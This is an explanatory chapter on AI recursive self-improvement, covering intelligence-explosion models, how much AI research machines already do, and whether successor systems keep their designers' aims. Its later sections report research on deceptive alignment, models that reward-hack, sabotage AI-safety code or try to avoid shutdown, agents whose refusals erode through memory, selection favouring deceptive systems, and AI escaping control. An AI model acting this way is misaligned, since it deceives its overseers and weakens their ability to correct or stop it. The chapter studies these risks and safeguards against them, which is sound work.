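Von Neumann's argument shows that complexity can rise from parent to child, but it doesn't explain where a good plan for $F$ would come from. Random changes and selection could find one, as in biology, though this might take a very long time. Good's argument replaces the random changes with a designer.

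### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published his argument in 1965. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. The argument can be broken into five steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than people do.
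4. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine could do the same, and so on, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 follows from the definition. Step 4 needs a little more support, because a machine could be a better designer than people and still be unable to improve on its own design. But people designed the first machine, so a better designer could probably improve on it, unless the design was already close to some limit.

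Step 5 is the weakest. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 points better, the next one 5 points better, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not, because ideas may become harder to find or the process may be held up by something other than intelligence.

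The argument doesn't need a claim as strong as Step 1, because even AI systems that do only part of the research could speed up the development of their successors. Whether progress runs away therefore depends on how strong this feedback is compared with the growing difficulty of further progress.

### Does each doubling take less time than the last?

A simple model makes the comparison exact. *Software efficiency* is how much AI capability developers get from a given amount of computation. If it doubles, they can train an equally good model with half the computation. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires total research to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling also takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before.

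Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software efficiency doubles, the amount of research they do per month doubles too. The next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research, but the work goes twice as fast:

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for this one}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results.

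| $r$ | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | the same time | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

With $r = 0.8$, progress continues but keeps slowing down. With $r = 1.25$, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 93 months, so the formula predicts infinite efficiency in a little under eight years. No real computer can be infinitely efficient, so $r$ has to fall at some point, and the model can't predict how much efficiency will have grown by then.

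The model also assumes that people contribute nothing, that doubling software efficiency doubles the research, and that experiments need no extra computers. Both results in the table depend on these assumptions as much as on $r$.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate $r$, which they call the return to R&D, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that software efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips have each grown about threefold a year as well, so

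$$r \approx \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1,$$

exactly on the boundary. But estimates of software progress differ widely. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put it at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones, while a later estimate by Ho, which covers more than pretraining, is 10 times a year. If research effort tripled in each case, these figures would give an $r$ of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1. Past data therefore can't settle whether $r$ is above or below 1.

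Research effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort would lower $r$ unless software efficiency also started growing faster.

### Generations and starting speeds

A new AI model can't do research until people or other models have trained and tested it. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one round of research, training and testing takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that capabilities can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

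Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. Efficiency would grow 64-fold in nine months and about two million-fold in eighteen. It would never become infinite, but it could still grow too fast for people to keep up.

Progress that starts fast won't necessarily accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this with a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and their effects die out if it is below 1. In the paper's basic model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing this number. Similarly, doubling the number of computers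 would halve all the times in the table above but leave the ratios at 1.19 and 0.87.

### The work that doesn't speed up

Research consists of many kinds of work, and AI may speed up only some of them. If it speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold speeds up the whole by a factor of $1/(0.2 + 0.08)$, or about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time, the rest would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 5. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

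Experiments may be the slow part of AI research, because training a test model takes chips and time no matter how quickly someone thought of the idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and similar work, and 10% into final training runs.

One reply is that the share of work AI doesn't speed up can shrink. If AI later speeds up 95% of the work tenfold, the overall speed-up rises to 6.9 times. Researchers can also adapt when AI speeds up thinking but not experiments, for example by planning each experiment more carefully or testing more ideas on small models. Even a 3.6-fold speed-up would fit more than three years of progress into one.

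A milder form of the objection allows for this kind of adaptation. Suppose doubling AI labor, with the same computers, raises research effort only by a factor of $2^a$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-a}$ times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if $r$ is greater than $1/a$. Economists often estimate $a$ from labor's share of spending. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If $a = 1/3$, each doubling takes 1.38 times as long as the last even when $r$ is 1.25, and progress accelerates only if $r$ is above 3.

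But a cost share measures the effect of a small change in labor, and it may be a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate directly how well labor can replace experimental compute, with inconclusive results.

The number of computers can also grow. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make AI more capable still. This *economic feedback loop* is slower than improving software, because someone has to build the chips and the data centers. In the United States, local opposition got at least 20 data-center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026.

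A related objection is that AI agents have so far contributed only the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) list several researchers who have observed this, including Andrej Karpathy and Terence Tao, and compare the agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will work very fast and then run out of apples. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They consider such spurts likely because AI will probably be better at some parts of model development than at others.

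### Estimating the whole loop

The model with $r$ assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition that can be applied while people still do much of it. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any growth in staff or computers, if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The last factor is how much capability rises with software efficiency. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. From past models, they estimate this factor at about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the index. The middle factor is how much research effort rises with each point. With $r = 1$, it has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so each additional point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

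To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, who estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback has not been strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

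They acknowledge that this calculation is rough, and the result depends heavily on $r$. With $r = 1$ and the fourfold gain, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. With $r = 2.1$, which follows from tenfold yearly software progress, the product is about 1.2, above the threshold. If the productivity gain was actually twofold, the product falls back to 0.6.

The 9% is also an average, and the return per point has probably been rising. If productivity had grown by only half over the first 12 points and reached the fourfold figure during the last four, the return on each of those four points would be 28%. In a note published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, two of the paper's authors write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

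Such an acceleration could be narrow. The loop requires only the abilities that help with AI research, and these may improve fastest on tasks where results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as making code run faster. Mathematics and software could then advance very rapidly while abilities that are harder to score improve slowly. But a narrow system might discover a more general way of learning, and the acceleration would then spread.

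### How much AI research do machines already do?

Whether recursive self-improvement has started depends partly on how the term is defined. According to METR's note, some writers use it for any feedback from AI to its own development, some for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only for AI development without people. The first kind of feedback clearly exists, and laboratories have published several measurements of it.

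In September 2026 Anthropic reported in a new index that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers in 64% of the research decisions compared, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

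In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He suspects the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

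None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Code is only one part of research, and a researcher can spend $600 a day on agents without discovering anything. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that nobody outside the AI companies can tell how much this speeds up the research, because the companies don't systematically report the necessary data. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

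METR made a more direct estimate in November 2026. It found that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in the newsletter thezvi. *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report from Denar.mk, also gives a factor of about two and mentions many remaining uncertainties. The estimate concerns an internal model that is presumably more capable than Opus 4.8. Spread over the same 16 index points, the speed-up is about 4% per point for a factor of 1.9 and 7% for a factor of 3, still below 15%. Over more points, the average would be lower.

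A few days after this estimate, Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which still puts the model below the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. The newsletter's author argues that Anthropic can't be confident of this, because METR had tested a model of similar ability.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion about its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. OpenAI says none of its GPT-5.6 models had reached that level. The tests included finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, writing faster kernels, and reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.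 The training-time score rose sharply. Like AlphaEvolve's tasks, these all have a definite answer or a number to improve.

Agents have done much worse on research without such a score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, a large budget and access to GPUs. The agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

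The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, handled the routine parts well. They read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within a day, sometimes because of results from poor or synthetic data, and then stuck to unpromising directions. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget, and one stopped seven hours before the deadline. If people still have to supply this judgment, it counts towards the slow share in the bottleneck formula.

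The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but laboratories have released stronger models since.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could improve itself by editing its own weights. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to them, along with some graded practice problems and a programming environment with the training tools switched off. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original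 weights, so the experiment didn't test whether an improved model would make better edits than its predecessor.

Forecasts also differ in what they predict. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in *effective compute*, the product of computing power and software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. Clark's forecast could come true without any such acceleration, because the system might build its successor no faster than people would.

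## Would a successor keep its designer's aims?

Even if an AI system could build its successor without people, as Clark forecasts, the successor might not pursue the same aims. An *aim* here is an outcome that a system's behavior steers towards across many situations, even if the system has no awareness. A designer's aim could be lost if the designer can't verify what the successor will do, if training produces an aim that only happened to match the training score, or if competition between systems favors traits that nobody chose.

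### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proof could build a successor that works the same way. Such an agent has a goal $G$ and a system $T$ of axioms and rules, and it takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action leads to $G$. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called agents that approve building similar agents "tiling" agents because, as the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains, the pattern repeats.

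The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one. If it could work them all out in advance, it would have little reason to build the successor. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ leads to $G$.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes leads to $G$.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but step 2 fails. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". For step 2, $T$ itself has to prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$ of the form "$b$ leads to $G$". But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that for any system that includes enough arithmetic,

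$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \quad \text{then } T \vdash P.$$

So $T$ can prove that its proofs of a statement are sound only if it can already prove that statement. To get step 2 for every possible action, $T$ would have to prove that every action, including the disastrous ones, leads to $G$. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, and it also affects an agent that rewrites itself. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), such an agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite was sound.

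One partial solution gives the successor a weaker system. If $T_2$ consists of $T_1$ plus axioms stating that $T_1$ is sound, an agent that uses $T_2$ can trust a successor that uses $T_1$. But an agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can have at most 99 generations of descendants, each with a weaker system than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

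*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act. The first agent then has to accept only particular conclusions, not every judgment the successor might make. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's theorem depends on a few standard rules about knowledge and proof, and the paper presents two logics that avoid the theorem while keeping a defensible account of what an agent knows and believes.

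### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, therefore looked for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to modify itself. Their simplest theorem assumes that the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how its code produces that behavior. For any plan $\pi$ that includes self-modification, let $\text{eff}(\pi)$ be a plan with the same outward behavior but no modification. Then

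$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{eff}(\pi)],$$

so modifying itself can't be strictly better than simply behaving in the new way.

The agent in this theorem chooses its response to every possible situation in one calculation, so it never has to trust later reasoning that it can't predict. Reasoning reliably about a more intelligent successor is the harder problem, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call *Vingean reflection* in a paper announced by MIRI's *New report* (2015). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.)

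Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that makes its decisions one at a time. Suppose it presses a button twice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times and $5 for pressing red both times. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, so it could gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. Their second theorem rules out such cases with an assumption that they call "bold and unjustifiable".

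Even a complete proof might be less reliable than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because the agent has to assume how likely various observations are and how reliable its memory is.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems rely on tests, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a successor fails a proportion $p$ of independent tests, it passes $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million cases, a designer would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real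 use, because a system may behave differently when tested, as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do.

### Learned optimizers

Training can give a successor an aim that was never part of the score it was trained on. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analyzed this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for weights that score well, and the resulting network may itself work by search, comparing possible actions by some internal standard. The researchers call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimizer. Its internal standard needn't match the training score, because many standards can lead to the same behavior on the training data.

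In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles and enemies, but it used these skills to get to the wrong place. The score was right, unlike the one Sims's falling creatures exploited, but the training levels didn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The experiment doesn't show that the agent contained a learned optimizer, since a simple habit of running right would produce the same result.

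Hubinger and colleagues consider *deceptive alignment* the most worrying case. A learned optimizer might have a different aim from its designers' and also represent the fact that it is in training. Behaving as they intended would then protect its aim from further changes, and it could behave differently after training.

### How good is the analogy with human evolution?

Natural selection favored genes that left more copies, but people don't generally aim to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. They want food, sex and company, which tended to lead to offspring in ancestral conditions, and many now use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of how a search can produce an optimizer whose aim differs from what the search selected for.

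Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two alignment researchers, doubt that this says much about AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope points out that evolution acted on genomes. A genome sets up the brain's learning rules and basic rewards, but a person's values form over a lifetime of experience, during which evolution can't correct them. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights directly and repeatedly in response to its behavior. Pope also argues that because modern people grew up in a world with contraception, comparing them with their ancestors is like comparing two models trained on different data, not like moving one trained model to new surroundings.

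Turner questions the assumption that a system will pursue its training signal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens certain computations in a network, which doesn't generally make the network seek reward. He and Pope think that how individual people acquire their values is better evidence about AI than how evolution shaped the species.

A defender of the analogy can accept much of this and still cite human evolution as proof that strong selection for one thing can produce systems that pursue another. Direct access to the weights doesn't prevent this, since Langosco's agent also learned by gradient descent. Turner's argument doesn't help a designer much, because if reward merely shapes a network, the designer can't assume the network will adopt the aim behind the reward, though it might adopt another that is just as acceptable.

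Pope's distinction also makes the analogy more relevant to machines that design successors. When a search edits a training script and a network then learns its weights from that script, selection acts on the script, as it did on the genome, and the aims form later. Najarro and Risi's walking robots worked similarly, because evolution set the rules for changing their connections but never the weights. Human evolution is therefore a poor model of an ordinary training run but a better one of an automated search over training methods. Unlike evolution, however, people can inspect and retrain the result.

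### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model on text from an older one. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this can pass on traits that the text doesn't mention. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write number sequences. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

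The researchers fine-tuned another "teacher" model to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained a "student" only on number sequences from this teacher, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to open questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' proof explains why. Suppose both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher then changes by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, its output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\alpha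 J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves opposite to the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the two models started from different weights, $\Delta$ would have no particular meaning in the student, for the same reason that crossover fails between networks with differently ordered units.

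In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect mainly to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Subliminal learning is therefore real but fragile. It can make reading the training data a less reliable check for a designer, but it doesn't pass on every trait of the older model.

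### Misalignment that spreads from one task

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tested whether cheating on one kind of task affects behavior on others. The researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a success signal. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, where these tricks could work.

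When the model learned to cheat during training, its behavior also got worse on tests unrelated to coding scores. For example, it cooperated with fictional attackers. When the researchers gave it a task from an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Further training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but some of the misbehavior remained in tasks where it acted as an agent.

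In another version, the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same, so the score alone didn't determine what the model learned, which fits Turner's view. The researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen vulnerable tasks, so these experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Mia Taylor and colleagues found a related effect in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless examples of reward hacking, the model tried to avoid being shut down in some tests.

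In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues studied agents that keep changing after deployment, testing changes to their models, memory, tools and workflows. One coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had built up a memory of past experience. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) cites the paper's example of an agent that might learn to give unnecessary refunds because its memory links them with high satisfaction ratings.

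The refund agent would be gaming a rating, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent gamed its score by removing markers. The coding agent probably came to refuse less often for a simpler reason: its memory held examples of completed tasks, and nothing rewarded it for continuing to refuse. When the researchers told it to treat these memories as references, not rules, it regained some but not all of its earlier caution.

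### Does selection favor selfish systems?

In these experiments, researchers could stop using a system that changed for the worse. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could make this difficult. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems already vary, developers base new ones on successful older ones, and customers adopt some much more widely than others. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to give AI systems more autonomy to keep up with their rivals. Systems that deceive people, acquire resources or resist shutdown may then spread faster, even if nobody wants this. He calls such systems selfish because of how they spread, and his argument doesn't require them to have selfish motives.

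Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature offer people little protection. Animals often help relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to people. Animals also return favors, but people might eventually have little to offer AI systems.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of this argument. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their instructions, did arithmetic for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, every output token cost 1 unit, so an agent lost money if it averaged more than 100 tokens per answer. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, with instructions reworded from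 those of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a control condition, the program removed agents at random. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

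The second market didn't reward mistakes, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The agents received no information about the payments and no feedback, so they couldn't have planned any of this. The control matters because rewording alone seemed to make the agents more accurate, although that change wasn't statistically significant. (Charging for tokens also breaks the assumption in Demski's first theorem, because it penalizes how an agent thinks as well as what it does.)

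The experiment shows that selection can change a trait nobody had put a price on, but the agents didn't become deceptive or selfish. A customer who cared about accuracy could have paid for it. Selection can also favor cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a donation game over ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those running GPT-4o and didn't reliably increase among those running Gemini 1.5.

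### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on *evolvable AI*, systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which employs one of the authors, says such systems could evolve faster than organisms because they could pass on what they had learned and improve their own design. Stuff reports that the authors consider catastrophe less likely while people keep breeder-like control, but think a system could still escape.

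The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that today's systems are domesticated. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thinks they overstate how close it is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection makes organisms selfish because they compete for resources, whereas people select AI for usefulness. It concludes that AI systems should tend to be submissive and flattering, and that the main danger is that they will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

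Control over breeding influences the result but doesn't guarantee the intended one. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces also got dogs that have trouble breathing. An AI system that people select for pleasing them may also learn to please them by misleading them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case, with AI systems that design their descendants and people who decide how much computing power each one gets. If the allocation depends on the sum of a system's real capability and its success at deceiving its evaluators, a system with 6 points of capability and no deception gets less than one with 5 points of capability and 2 of deception. If both only copy themselves and start in equal numbers, the deceptive one makes up 82% of the population after ten generations, since $(7/6)^{10} \approx 4.7$.

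In Harris's full model, systems can become both more capable and more deceptive, and under certain conditions selection drives both traits to their highest reachable values. Purely automatic scoring would remove the reward for deceiving people, though systems could still game the score. The model treats capability and deception as independent, and it leaves out the possibility that systems communicate with each other or respond strategically to people. It also assumes that deception benefits a system. If evaluators caught deception often enough and withdrew computing power, selection would work against it.

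Müller and colleagues say in their reply that deception could help AI systems escape human control. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this behavior. The experiments show that some AI systems have an ability needed for the ecosystem scenario, but a population would also have to survive outside its developers' control for many generations. Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should act before there is evidence of such survival because the possible harm is so great. Their argument for precaution doesn't establish how near the danger is.

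Selection might favor helpful behavior even without a breeder. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that can spend effort on reproducing or on helping people, who in turn support AI. Systems that don't help may also gain from this support, so mutual benefit alone doesn't sustain the help. But selection can favor a mixture of helpful and self-directed behavior if the mixture gives the best long-run growth. This requires a minimum "targeting accuracy", presumably meaning that enough of the benefit reaches the right systems. Below that minimum, selection favors systems that give no help.

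### A loss of 1% per generation

A small chance of losing an aim in each generation can add up. If a successor keeps its parent's aim with a probability of 99%, the losses are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the aim survives 100 generations is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Both assumptions are doubtful. Losses may not be independent because some designs could be much more stable than others. If one design in a hundred loses its aim immediately and the rest never do, the loss in the first generation is still 1%, but 99% keep the aim after 100 generations. Many systems may also share a base model and therefore the same flaw. If there is a 1% chance per generation that they all fail together, then after 100 generations there is a 37% chance that every system keeps the aim and a 63% chance that none does.

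Correction changes the result even more. In a large population, selection for or against the aim has a similar effect. The table shows what happens if every system starts with the right aim and, in each generation, 1% of the offspring of parents with that aim lose it.

| Correction or selection | Share with the original aim after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| People repair 10% of the systems without the aim in each generation | 91% |
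| Systems with the aim leave 5% more descendants | 79% |
| Systems with the aim leave 5% fewer descendants | 1% |

Unlike an organism, a designer of software can also keep an exact copy of the first system and compare each new one with that original instead of with its parent, so that small changes don't accumulate unnoticed. Harris's model includes "locked" copies, which produce only more copies of themselves and so preserve all their traits, including any deception that evaluators have rewarded.

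People can repair a successor only if they notice that it has lost the original aim. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, revised its own problem-solving rules, but its user had to remove unproductive rules by hand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. If successors become harder to understand and people can repair only 1% of the faulty ones per generation, the share with the original aim eventually falls to 50%.

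## What safeguards apply to machines that make successors?

People can repair or withdraw a faulty successor more easily if they control how it is made. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) propose limiting all robot reproduction to one or a few central facilities. Printers and robotic arms there would build the offspring, as in the Robot Fabricator, and robots outside could not make others. Staff could count the robots, limit daily production, test each robot before release, and stop production with a "kill switch".

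The daily limit matters because robots that copy themselves multiply exponentially. If ten robots could each build one copy a month anywhere, and every copy did the same, there would be 40,960 robots after a year. A facility limited to five a day adds at most 1,825 in a year, however many robots are already outside.

A central facility deals directly with *multiplication risk*, in which a growing population uses up space, energy or raw materials. It does less about *maladaptation risk*, in which robots get better at their task in a way that harms people. Eiben and colleagues give the example of robots that cut up car tires because they need rubber. Tests before release might catch this, but only if the testers think of the right situation, and the switch prevents new robots from being made but doesn't stop those already at work. *Domination risk* is the possibility that robots become so capable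 or reliable that they end up making decisions for people. The facility hardly addresses this, since robots could reach that position while passing every test, and by then people might not want to use the switch.

A robot's genome is a computer file, so staff can also inspect or delete it before anyone builds the robot. Eiben and colleagues consider giving robots built-in values, such as no tendency to reproduce independently. Evolution could change those values like any other trait, so the facility would have to check them in every new robot. People may also weaken the safeguards, because they grow fond of robots, and selection could favor robots that people find appealing. Some might see an evolving population as a form of life and question whether it is right to shut it down.

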